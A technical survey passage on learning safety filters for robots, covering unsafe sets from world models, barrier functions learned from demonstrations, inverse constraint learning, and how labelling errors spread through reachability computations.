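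| Random runs added | Failure states in the data | Accuracy of the failure classifier | Balanced accuracy of the unsafe set, classifier only | With the second failure set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 91% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 89% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 96% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

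With no random runs, the classifier had no failures to learn from and still scored 82%, because the obstacle covers only about a fifth of the map. The unsafe set computed from this classifier was no better than a guess. The second failure set helped most here and made no difference once there were 500 random runs. The classifier and the world model both improved with more data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The drop at 100 runs suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

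The method treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. This was nearly true in the experiment because the expert runs chosen for it avoided only the states from which a collision was inevitable. The area beyond the edge of the map was also unfamiliar, but it was harmless. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the second failure set so that the filter would not penalise the car for escaping there. On a real robot, an engineer would have to know in advance which unfamiliar regions are harmless.

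Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous can also make a filter intervene much more often. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode 38% of actions and left the task unfinished in 8% of runs, compared with 7% and 1% for the ordinary filter.

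The difference was larger on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over, it fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because replayed actions cannot adapt after the filter intervenes, this test did not measure how often the robot could still finish its move.

Sometimes even the safety policy's action leads to an unfamiliar state. The robot then has no reliable action, so the method makes it stop and ask for help. In the Jenga setup, a block of a new colour did not trigger a stop, but larger visual changes did.

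### Wrong predictions about familiar states

A world model can also be wrong about situations that look familiar, and the error can make the unsafe set too large or too small. Nakamura and colleagues produced an unsafe set that was too large by training a world model for their simulated vehicle on runs that only went straight or turned left. The labels for the obstacle were still correct, but the filter rejected every state from which only a right turn could avoid a collision. The safety value function assumes the vehicle will take the best available action, but the model had no data on what a right turn would do. This error takes away some of the robot's free space, whereas a model that predicts an escape route where none exists makes the unsafe set too small and can cause a crash.

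Cao and Bansal created that more dangerous error with a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The car crashed with either of two filters, UNISafe and ACoFi. UNISafe's uncertainty measure barely changed when the car entered the zone, because its networks had all learned from the same slower runs and made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi adjusts its threshold when the learned value function differs from its training target, but here both came from the same faulty world model and matched as the car headed for the obstacle.

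Their own method uses an error the robot can observe: the distance between the latent state the model predicted for the current step and the one the encoder computes from the new image. The method uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next predicted latent state, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then uses the lowest value of V within that radius instead of the value at its centre. If V is 0.5 at the centre but falls to −0.1 somewhere within the radius, the safety policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the prediction error jumped, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

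Cao and Bansal also tested the method on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed successful and failed throws in 480 runs, 20 for each combination of filter, condition and type of throw. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato from the pan, their filter and UNISafe both prevented most failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the arm stuck, while their filter completed the task most often.

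The method comes with a guarantee, but only about prediction errors. It limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius. For the settings of the simulated task and a run of 100 steps, the limit is

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 47%

with at least 95% probability, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The error could therefore exceed the radius at almost half the steps without breaking the guarantee. The filter also reacts only after an error has appeared, which is too late if the first bad prediction is the one that causes the crash.

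Comparing latent states also can't reveal a fact the encoder drops. If neither the predicted latent state nor the encoded one represents the block in the maze, the two can agree perfectly while the ball rolls into the block.

### Carrying a latent guarantee to the true system

A barrier function computed on latent states guarantees something about the world model. To make it hold for the robot, an engineer needs to leave a margin for the model's errors. Let h(z) be the latent barrier function, L the steepest slope it has anywhere, and γ the largest gap, over all states, between how fast the latent state really changes and how fast the model predicts it will. A wrong prediction can make h fall faster than planned, but by no more than Lγ, so the barrier condition becomes

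dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lγ

When h has fallen to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall further. With L = 1, γ = 0.2 and α = 2, h may fall to −0.1 but no lower. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, prove that the true system avoids failure if no failure state is encoded as a latent state with h ≥ −Lγ/α. Because γ is a maximum over all states, a low average error on test data is not enough for this guarantee.

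This condition deals with dropped information by excluding any latent state that could stand for a failure. If every latent state could, nothing remains to certify. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, instead measure how much the dropped information matters and add a second margin for it. For each latent state z, they choose one of the true states on its fiber as a reference and require h(z) to be no higher than that state's true margin l. The *fiber defect* D(z) is the most by which l can drop below the reference value at any other reachable state on the fiber. If D̄ is the largest defect over all latent states, then a run that starts with h ≥ −Lγ/α always satisfies

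l(s) ≥ h(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

The lower limit is negative, so the inequality does not yet rule out failure. To rule it out, the engineer has to subtract Lγ/α + D̄ from h, enforce the result as the new barrier function, and check that it still passes the barrier test.

In one example, a visible quantity z stays at 0.5 and a hidden quantity v starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The true margin is 1 − z − 0.5v, but the latent barrier function is 1 − z, so the filter always computes 0.5. If v settles at 0.625, it never exceeds 0.8. With v = 0 as the reference, the defect is then 0.4 and the true margin never falls below 0.1. If v settles at 2, the true margin falls to −0.5 while the filter still computes 0.5.

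If the hidden quantity can grow without limit and the true margin falls as it grows, no finite margin is enough. Mootz and colleagues show this with a pole balanced on a moving cart, where failure means leaving the track and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. They started two runs with the pole in the same position, one with the cart at rest in the middle of the track and the other with the cart already moving, 1.5 m from the middle. The latent states and actions were identical throughout, but the first cart left the track after 9 seconds and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The model predicted the latent states perfectly, and no monitor that receives only latent states and actions could distinguish the runs.

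They then trained 60 encoders that compress the four numbers describing the cart and pole into two. Half had an extra training loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. Model error did not distinguish the two groups, and was on average slightly larger with the extra loss (1.29) than without it (0.96). The estimated fiber defect separated them completely, with a median of 0.03 with the extra loss and 0.80 without it. Subtracting both margins left a region to certify for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss and for none of the 29 usable encoders without it.

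All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in the tests, so the comparison is about what an engineer could prove rather than how often the cart failed. The proof is incomplete because both margins were estimated from sampled states. The number of encoders with a region left also depended on the choice of α, falling from 29 to 3 at α = 1. Estimating the margins also required the cart's true position, which a robot with only camera images doesn't have. Computing the overlap requires only labelled transitions, and engineers can use it to compare encoders, but it doesn't give a margin for the true system.

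## Inferring the set from safe demonstrations

Sometimes there are many recordings in which nothing went wrong, but no labelled failures. A carmaker, for example, may have years of uneventful test drives and very few crashes. These recordings contain only safe states, but a classifier also needs examples of unsafe ones. Each method in this section generates these examples differently, and how it does so largely determines which set it learns.

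### Barrier functions from expert trajectories

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), Robey, Hu and colleagues use an expert's recorded states and actions to learn a barrier function h for a system with known dynamics. They draw a ball of radius ε around each recorded state and call the union of these balls D. They then surround D with a thin layer, N, and sample points from it, on a grid or at random, as negative examples. The expert never visited these points, and nobody checked whether they are dangerous.

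Training then imposes three conditions, in which each γ is a positive constant:

h ≥ γ_safe at the recorded states

h ≤ −γ_unsafe at the sampled points in N

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ γ_dyn at each recorded state, under the expert's own action

The third is the barrier condition with some room to spare. It uses the expert's action as evidence that a suitable action exists.

These conditions apply only at a finite number of points, so the proof relies on smoothness to cover the states in between. If every point in N is within ε̄ of a sample and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, then h is at most −γ_unsafe + Lε̄ anywhere in N, which is negative if L is below γ_unsafe/ε̄. The other two conditions extend to nearby states in the same way. In a two-dimensional test, γ_unsafe was 0.3 and ε̄ was 0.033, so the slope of h near the negative examples had to stay below 9. Robey and colleagues checked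 that all the conditions of the proof held in this test.

A function with Lipschitz constant L can't fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe over a distance shorter than (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L. The method therefore drops the first condition for recorded states closer than this to a negative example, which makes the learned region smaller.

If all the conditions hold, the region h ≥ 0 lies inside D, and the controls can keep the system in that region. This prevents failures only if D contains no failure states. Robey and colleagues ensure that it contains none by requiring D to lie inside a *geometric safe set* S, which the engineer writes by hand, for example as a minimum distance between vehicles. Without S, the engineer would have to assume that the expert never came within ε of a failure state.

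In the two-dimensional test, S contained every state whose coordinates were both at most 1. The expert circled the origin at a distance of about 0.3, and the negative examples lay on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. The learned safe region was a ring between about 0.23 and 0.40. None of the negative examples was dangerous, because with no control the system drifts from any of them to the origin. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests that the engineer can treat the hole in the middle of the ring as safe if every path from it out of S crosses the ring.

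Covering a region with samples also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. If it takes 60 points to cover each dimension, two dimensions need 3,600 points and six need about 47 billion. Robey and colleagues' second test had six dimensions, with two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 apart. For every starting position the researchers tried, the learned filters kept the aircraft apart, including a filter trained on flights that people had steered in a video game. But the researchers drew the negative examples from states in which the aircraft were less than 0.55 apart, so the failure set came from the separation rule and not from the demonstrations.

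### Other sources of negative examples

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to robots that estimate their state from camera images and know their dynamics only approximately. It tightens the barrier condition enough to cover the largest possible errors in the model and the state estimate. The method still uses the hand-written set S, and the proof still requires D to lie inside it.

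The negative examples come from the demonstrations. An algorithm finds the recorded states at the edge of the data, which are rarely among the nearest neighbours of other states, and relabels them as unsafe. In a lane-keeping task in the driving simulator CARLA, this turned 40% of the expert's states into negative examples, although the expert had driven through all of them safely.

The filter was trained on a left turn and tested on another course, where one run ended in a collision even though the filter received the car's exact state. The collision doesn't contradict the proof, because the training procedure only approximates the conditions the proof requires, and according to the paper, meeting all of them may be impossible in practice. An engineer therefore can't rely on the guarantee without checking those conditions for the trained network.

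*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) takes its negative examples from a robot that is learning to imitate the expert. The method trains h to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's, assuming that the expert's are safe and the learner's are not. It doesn't need the expert's actions. The assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves, because a good imitator visits the same states as the expert, and those states are then labeled both safe and unsafe. In a simulation without obstacles, the learned function still marked an area around the expert's path as safe and the rest as unsafe.

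All these methods mainly learn where the expert went, except where a written rule supplies negative examples. An expert may have avoided a place because it was dangerous or because there was no reason to go there, and we can't tell which from the visited states alone.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

*Inverse constraint learning* uses the expert's goal to distinguish states the expert avoided from states the expert had no reason to visit. Suppose a driver who wants to arrive quickly takes 12 seconds to go around a patch of ground, when driving straight across would take 10. The driver is probably avoiding something on the patch. Staying out of a field far from both routes gives no such evidence, because crossing it would not have saved time.

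*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) applies this idea to systems with known dynamics. It samples trajectories that the expert could have taken and that would have done better on the expert's objective, treats them as unsafe, and searches for an unsafe set consistent with both these trajectories and the safe demonstrations. In the example, the set must include some part of the straight route, but one demonstration isn't enough to determine which part of the patch is unsafe.

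Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the problem as a game between two players. The policy player looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the current constraint. The constraint player assigns a cost c to each state or action, and chooses the c that maximises

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

where J(π, c) is the expected total cost of a run under the learner's policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. At first there is no constraint, so the policy drives straight across the patch. The constraint player then puts a high cost on the states that the policy visited and the expert did not. The next policy might cut a corner of the patch, and the next constraint covers that corner as well.

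Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of these constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert. This result applies to the demonstrated task and doesn't show that the learned constraint is the true one. Two constraints that differ only in places the expert never goes fit the demonstrations equally well, but a new task might take the robot there.

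The learned constraint may also forbid too much. If the policy player explores widely, the constraint player does best by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by using several tasks that share the same constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. Each task takes the expert to different states, which the constraint must then allow.

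They also give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint uniquely, but it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a grid of 100 cells with four actions. Each expert must also have been able to obtain more reward by breaking the constraint.

The policy player can cause real failures if it explores outside a simulator, and methods that avoid exploration usually need recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. The method learns a dynamics model from them and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with a higher reward, which serve as negative examples. It also relies on the expert's behaviour being locally optimal, so if a small change would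 have raised the reward, a constraint must have ruled it out. In simulated control tasks, this produced safer policies than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets. However, the dynamics model is trained only on the expert's transitions, so it may be wrong about trajectories far from them.

### Which set the game recovers

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect version of this game would recover the unsafe set. Many researchers had assumed it would recover the failure set.

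Their argument starts with a lemma about two experts with the same goal and dynamics. One chooses the best policy that never enters the failure set, and the other chooses the best policy that never enters the unsafe set. The lemma states that both have the same optimal policies, because they are choosing from the same policies. Any policy that avoids the unsafe set also avoids the failure set, which is part of it, and any policy that never fails must avoid the unsafe set, because failure is inevitable from there. In the wall example, a driver who avoids only the wall and a driver who avoids every state with d < v²/(2a) drive identically, so no number of recordings can show which rule the driver is following.

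The theorem then considers a single, idealised round of the game. There is no constraint yet, and the policy player receives a bonus for acting randomly, so it visits every state some of the time. A perfect classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's gives

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the value is log 2, or about 0.7. If the expert never visits the state, the value is infinite, and the learned set consists of the states with an infinite value. It contains the whole unsafe set, because a successful expert never enters it. It contains nothing else only if the expert visits every safe state, which the theorem ensures by giving the expert the same bonus for randomness.

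The result depends heavily on the assumption that the expert's demonstrations cover the whole safe set. Because the learner goes everywhere, the classifier forbids everything the expert didn't do, including safe behavior, which is the outcome Kim and colleagues warned about. For example, a driver with brakes of 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the driver always keeps another 5 m in reserve, the classifier forbids being closer than 15 m to the wall at that speed, although only distances under 10 m are unsafe. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is difficult to guarantee in practice. With several tasks, the demonstrations for each one can cover just part of the safe set, but together they must cover all of it.

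To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile car and a sluggish one that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. Both drive forward at 0.6 by default. The agile car can raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5 and the sluggish car by up to 0.7, and each car's turn rate has the same limit as its speed change. A disturbance can push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, just faster than the strongest push, which is 0.85 along a diagonal, so it can always back away. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can force it into the obstacle.

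Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations, with different starting points and goals, from experts that knew where the obstacle was. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm separately for each car and computed the true unsafe sets on a grid of 8 million points. In the plots, the learned sets resemble the true ones. The agile car's set is close to the obstacle, and the sluggish car's is larger. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. The plots are the main evidence because the paper's accuracy scores, according to their caption, compare the learned sets with the obstacle rather than the unsafe sets.

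### Moving the learned set to another vehicle

Changing a vehicle's brakes changes its unsafe set, even though the failure set, such as a wall it must not hit, stays the same. Earlier researchers expected learned constraints to carry over between robots. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares these constraints to a speed limit, which is the same for every vehicle. In its experiments, a constraint learned from a simulated walking robot also worked for a simpler robot and for a copy of the walker with two disabled legs. Qadri and colleagues point out that this literature often uses agile systems, whose unsafe set is almost the same as the failure set, so the difference between the two sets is easy to miss.

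The braking vehicle shows what can go wrong when the difference is large. Suppose the demonstrations cover the whole safe set and the new vehicle travels at 10 m/s. The engineer can either use the learned set unchanged or treat it as a failure set and rerun the reachability computation with the new vehicle's brakes.

| Brakes in the demonstrations | Brakes of the new vehicle | Edge of the learned set | Edge after recomputing | Correct edge |
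|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 20 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 10 m | 20 m | 20 m |

With the same brakes, recomputing changes nothing, as with stop signals that mark the unsafe set exactly. By the safety Bellman equation, V(s) is never greater than the best next value, so if V replaces l as the margin, the first sweep returns

min{ V(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) } = V(s)

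and adds no state. An engineer who isn't sure whether a set is the failure set or the unsafe set can therefore recompute it in either case, as long as the set is accurate.

If the demonstrations come from a vehicle with weaker brakes than the new one, the learned set is larger than necessary. For example, the filter intervenes at 20 m even though the new vehicle could stop from 10 m. Recomputing the set for the new vehicle doesn't help, because the computation can only add states to a failure set.

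The opposite case is dangerous. An unsafe set learned from a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² excludes the state 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s. From that state, a vehicle that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² will hit the wall at 5 m/s even if it brakes fully. Recomputing with the weaker brakes solves the problem by adding every state from which the vehicle cannot avoid entering the learned set. In this example, the vehicle enters that set about 5 m from the wall, at about 7 m/s, where even the stronger brakes could no longer stop it in time. After the recomputation, the edge of the unsafe set at 10 m/s is 20 m from the wall.

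Qadri and colleagues' own ordering of the sets implies that a transfer of this kind, from a moderately agile system to a sluggish one, is exact, although they describe it as overly cautious. The learned set contains the failure set, so recomputing from it under the sluggish system's dynamics gives at least that system's true unsafe set. The learned set also lies inside that unsafe set, and recomputing from the unsafe set under the same dynamics would add nothing, so the result can't be any larger.

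This argument holds only if one vehicle can do everything the other can. If the first brakes better and the second steers better, the learned set may include states from which the second could steer away and omit states from which it could not stop. Recomputing the set would correct only the omissions.

### Training barrier functions on the inferred labels

Learning the unsafe set is an advantage for a barrier function because the set includes the last moments before a crash, which were labeled safe in the accident videos. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses inverse constraint learning to produce better labels. The method needs the system's dynamics, safe demonstrations and a reference controller that performs the task without regard for safety.

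They train a constraint function to give −1 for the expert's states and +1 for states visited by the reference controller with the current filter. As the filter improves, the function concentrates on the states that the expert avoided. They then simulate new runs with the reference controller alone, label each state as unsafe if its value is at or above a threshold δ, and train the barrier function on these labels. To save time, they train the barrier function only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they search a grid of actions for the one closest to the reference controller's choice that doesn't lead to a forbidden state.

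The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal, for four simulated systems. It compares the method with Lindemann and colleagues' relabelling of edge states and with a barrier function trained on true labels.

| System | Relabelled edge states | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
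| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai conclude that the inferred labels perform comparably to the true ones. That conclusion is reasonable for the first three systems but not for the quadrotor, which crashed about eleven times as often with the inferred labels. Part of that gap comes from the grid search. When they trained the barrier function in every round instead, the quadrotor's collisions fell to 9.3%.

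The experiments also suited the method because the experts were filtered controllers built for the purpose. The method treats any departure from the reference controller as a sign of danger. If a human driver keeps to the left of an empty road out of habit and the reference controller drives down the middle, the method adds the middle of the road to the unsafe set. Yang and Sibai note that such departures make the learned set too large. Even in their simplest test, the learned function marked open space far from the obstacle as unsafe because the demonstrations stayed near the obstacle.

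Results were highly sensitive to the threshold δ, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems. Yang and Sibai recommend choosing it by testing several values on validation data. If that test counts collisions, someone must be able to recognise a failure, but the method was meant for cases where failures are hard to specify.

### Recovering the failure set itself

A set that doesn't depend on the demonstrator's dynamics would be easier to reuse. Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a set from each, and keeping only the states that all the sets contain. They leave testing this to future work.

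For vehicles travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 2.5, 5 and 10 m/s², the learned sets begin 20 m, 10 m and 5 m from the wall. Their intersection begins at 5 m, so it is the set learned from the strongest brakes, not the wall. It is still useful, because recomputing from it gives the correct edge for any vehicle with weaker brakes. A vehicle that can brake at 20 m/s² needs only 2.5 m to stop, so it would still have to brake too early.

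With real data, the intersection would also remove some false alarms, since a safe state has to appear in only one group of demonstrations to be excluded. But it would miss more failures, because it omits any failure state that even one of the learned sets wrongly omits.

Qadri and colleagues also mention learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the classifier receives only the distance to the wall, it can't represent a stopping distance that varies with speed. Some vehicles in the recordings will have parked very close to the wall, so every positive distance counts as safe and only contact with the wall counts as unsafe. But the engineer has to know which features matter. If vehicles may dock by touching the wall gently, the recordings include contact, and a classifier that doesn't receive the speed can't distinguish docking from a crash.

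*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) supports the idea in grid worlds where the rules limit how often an agent may enter certain cells. Copying the demonstrated behaviour remained safe when the task changed but not when the dynamics did. The paper's method, which infers limits on visits and has a default solution to fall back on, remained safe in both cases.

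Knowing the shape of the obstacle can also be enough. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, let one robot infer the position of an obstacle from the way another robot's safety filter changes its actions. Suppose the second robot is at position 0 on a line and wants to move 4 m forward, but its filter allows only 2 m. The first robot knows that the obstacle has a radius of 1 m, that h is the squared distance to its centre θ minus the squared radius, and that the filter lets h lose at most half its value per step. Since the filter intervened, h must have fallen by exactly half:

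(θ − 2)² − 1 = ½(θ² − 1)

The solutions are θ = 7 and θ = 1. The filter held the robot back, so the obstacle must be ahead of the robot's new position at 2 m, which leaves θ = 7. The first robot can recover the obstacle itself, rather than the unsafe set around it, only because it knows the dynamics, the intended action, the filter's rule and the obstacle's radius. Nobody could supply the equivalent of that radius for a spill or rough handling.

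## How an error in the labels moves the unsafe set

Some labels in the failure set will be wrong, no matter how an engineer obtains it. The safety computation works backwards from the labels, so one wrong label can change the result for many correctly labelled states. A few of these errors do no harm, but others remove a region many times larger than the mislabelled one from the unsafe set.

### Errors in one direction

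If the labelled failure set contains every true failure and some false alarms, any policy that stays out of it also stays out of the true failure set, so every state the computation accepts is safe. The computed unsafe set is at least as large as the true one, so the agent loses some freedom. If the labels instead miss some failures and contain no false alarms, the computed unsafe set is at most as large as the true one, and the states the computation accepts are no longer guaranteed to be safe.

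Jang and Xiao (2026) prove this property, called monotonicity, for margin functions in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. If one margin is never higher than another, its minimum along any path is no higher either, and the same holds for the best path. They use this to simplify crowded scenes. Their network can handle six round obstacles near the robot, so when there are more, they replace pairs with the smallest disc that covers both. This can add false alarms but never removes a real obstacle. In simulated scenes with eight discs, merging increased the share of the area covered by obstacles from 10.5% to 17.3%, and the network accepted 86% of the true safe set, compared with 98.5% in scenes with four discs.

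Engineers can also use monotonicity when they choose a classifier's threshold. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold that blocks far too many actions, then relaxing it until the agent can learn its task. This shifts errors towards false alarms, but a failure that the classifier labels safe with high confidence will still get past any usable threshold.

Most sets of labels contain both kinds of error, and their effect depends on where they are. Labelling a state as failed when it hasn't failed yet but failure is unavoidable doesn't change the unsafe set, because that state is already in it. A missed failure deep inside an obstacle is also harmless if the vehicle can't get there without crossing correctly labelled states. But the correctly labelled strip has to be thick enough that the computation can't skip over it. At 10 m/s and ten decisions a second, the vehicle moves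 1 m between decisions. A computation that checks the margin only at each decision can find a path that crosses a labelled strip half a metre deep between checks and ends inside the obstacle.

### From the margin to the value

Errors in both directions are manageable if they are small in every state. Suppose the learned margin l̂ never differs from the true margin l by more than e:

l(s) − e ≤ l̂(s) ≤ l(s) + e

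Lowering a margin by e everywhere lowers its value function by exactly e, because the best path remains the best and its smallest margin drops by e. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, prove that this also holds for the discounted safety Bellman equation, including the version that averages over random next states. Let V̂ be the value function computed from l̂. By monotonicity, V̂ lies between the value functions of l − e and l + e, so

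V(s) − e ≤ V̂(s) ≤ V(s) + e

The error in the value never exceeds the error in the margin, however long the time horizon. A filter that requires V̂ ≥ e instead of V̂ ≥ 0 therefore accepts only states where V ≥ 0.

Suppose the vehicle from the wall example must stay 1 m clear of the wall, but the labellers marked only distances below 0.5 m as failures. Then l = d − 1, l̂ = d − 0.5 and e = 0.5. At 10 m/s the vehicle needs 10 m to stop, so from 10.7 m it stops 0.7 m from the wall. The filter accepts this state because V̂ = 0.2, but the true value is −0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter requires the correct distance at this speed, 11 m.

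The threshold restores the true set exactly in this case because the error is the same everywhere. If the error varies, the filter may also reject safe states with a true value of up to 2e. Near the wall, these states form a strip at most 1 m wide. But if a car that can't stop or turn round is approaching a tunnel with 0.3 m to spare on each side, its smallest margin will be at most 0.3 m whatever it does. Even if the learned margin is correct there, a threshold of 0.5 rejects every state on the approach.

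The size of the error also depends on which quantity we measure. With a half-metre error in the margin, the learned rule allows the vehicle to travel at 2.2 m/s exactly 1 m from the wall, where the true rule requires it to be stationary.

Only the sign of a classifier's output has a clear meaning, so there is no true margin to compare the output with, but a similar argument works. Let m be the highest output that the classifier gives to any true failure. A filter that requires V̂ > m will then avoid every failure. However, m depends on all possible failures, including those that nobody has recorded, so calibration replaces it with a level that most failures stay below.

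### Why accuracy gives no such bound

A classifier's accuracy is the share of states it labels correctly, whereas e and m depend on the worst state. In an otherwise empty room of 10 m by 10 m, a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m covers 0.8% of the floor, so a classifier that labels the whole room as free is 99.2% accurate.

This classifier has a large e. If the obstacle's centre is 4 m from the nearest wall, a margin that includes only the walls is 4 at that point, while the true margin is −0.5, so e is at least 4.5. A threshold of 4.5 keeps the robot away from the obstacle, but it confines a robot that can stop instantly to one square metre in the middle of the room.

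The classifier that Seo and colleagues trained without examples of failure had the same weakness. It had high accuracy but produced a useless unsafe set.

Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, would reveal the problem with these two classifiers, since missing the only obstacle lowers it to about 50%. It helps less when there are many obstacles. A classifier that finds 99 out of 100 equally large obstacles recognises 99% of the failure states, but it does not protect a vehicle whose route leads to the one it missed.

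### How far one missed obstacle reaches

When labellers miss an obstacle, the computation loses every state from which hitting it was unavoidable. Suppose a barrier 0.5 m deep lies across the road, nobody labels it, and the vehicle cannot steer around it. Let d be the distance to the front of the barrier. Over speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, the mislabelled region has an area of 0.5 × 10 = 5, in metres times metres per second. The true unsafe set also contains the stopping distance in front of the barrier, which adds

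∫ v²/(2a) dv from 0 to 10 = 10³/(6 × 5) ≈ 33

The computed unsafe set is therefore missing an area of about 38, almost eight times the mislabelled area. At 10 m/s, the barrier accounts for only 0.5 m of the missing 10.5 m.

For a top speed v, braking deceleration a and a barrier of depth D, the ratio of the two areas is 1 + v²/(6aD). Raising the top speed to 20 m/s increases the ratio from about 8 to 28, and halving the braking to 2.5 m/s² increases it to 14. The ratio is highest for thin obstacles, because they take up little space but require the same stopping distance. For a barrier 5 cm deep, it is about 68. Tests of the classifier on evenly spread states will rarely include such an obstacle, although its absence from the labels affects a large part of the unsafe set.

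False alarms spread the same way. If the classifier mistakes a shadow of the same depth for a barrier, the vehicle loses an area of about 38 that it could have used safely.

Jang and Xiao give a limit on how far an error can spread. They cap the margin at a positive constant δ, which doesn't change its sign and so leaves the unsafe set the same. Over a horizon of τ seconds, an obstacle has no effect on the value of any state farther away than vτ + δ, where v is the top speed. In their experiments, a simulated car moves at 0.6 units per second, with a horizon of one second and a cap of 0.2, so a wrong label more than 0.8 units away doesn't affect the value of the car's state. A longer horizon would increase that distance.

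### When false alarms leave no permitted action

Monotonicity protects an agent that starts in the computed safe set as long as the labels stay fixed. But a classifier that judges each new camera image can raise a false alarm in front of a moving vehicle, which may put the vehicle outside the computed safe set even if its earlier actions were correct.

In the earlier example, a vehicle is caught between a wall 12 m ahead and a braking lorry close behind. If the wall is actually a shadow that the classifier has mislabelled, the vehicle could safely drive on, but according to the labels no action avoids both. The filter picks the action with the highest value, which is to stop after 13.5 m. Driving into the shadow does no damage, but the vehicle would have to move 15 m to leave the lorry enough room to stop. The labelling error therefore causes the lorry to hit the vehicle at about 2.7 m/s.

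A switching filter always has an action to execute, even if it is a bad one, but a barrier filter needs an extra rule for when no action is permitted. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a fixed number of gradient steps to search for a permitted action and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train one network to handle both cases. If the task policy proposes action a₀, the network learns to choose the action a with the smallest loss

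‖a − a₀‖² + λ max(0, Q(s,a) + δ)

Here Q is the worst violation predicted after action a, δ is a small safety margin, and λ is a large weight. Q is positive if the agent will fail. If some actions are permitted, the loss favours the one closest to the proposal. Otherwise the second term is positive for every action, and the network moves towards the action with the lowest Q. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best action under this loss has a Q at most D²/λ above the minimum, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For a single steering command between −1 and 1 and λ = 400, this bound is 0.01.

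In one test of the method, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to keep clear of boxes representing a person. After a strong push in simulation, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person, although its training included no specific reward for doing so. Falling away is a good response to a real hazard, but the same rule would make the vehicle in front of the lorry brake for the shadow, because it minimises harm according to the labels. A signed distance gives a doubtful shadow the same weight as a lorry that is certainly there. The boxes in the humanoid experiment were defined by a formula, so the results don't show how the method copes with wrong labels.

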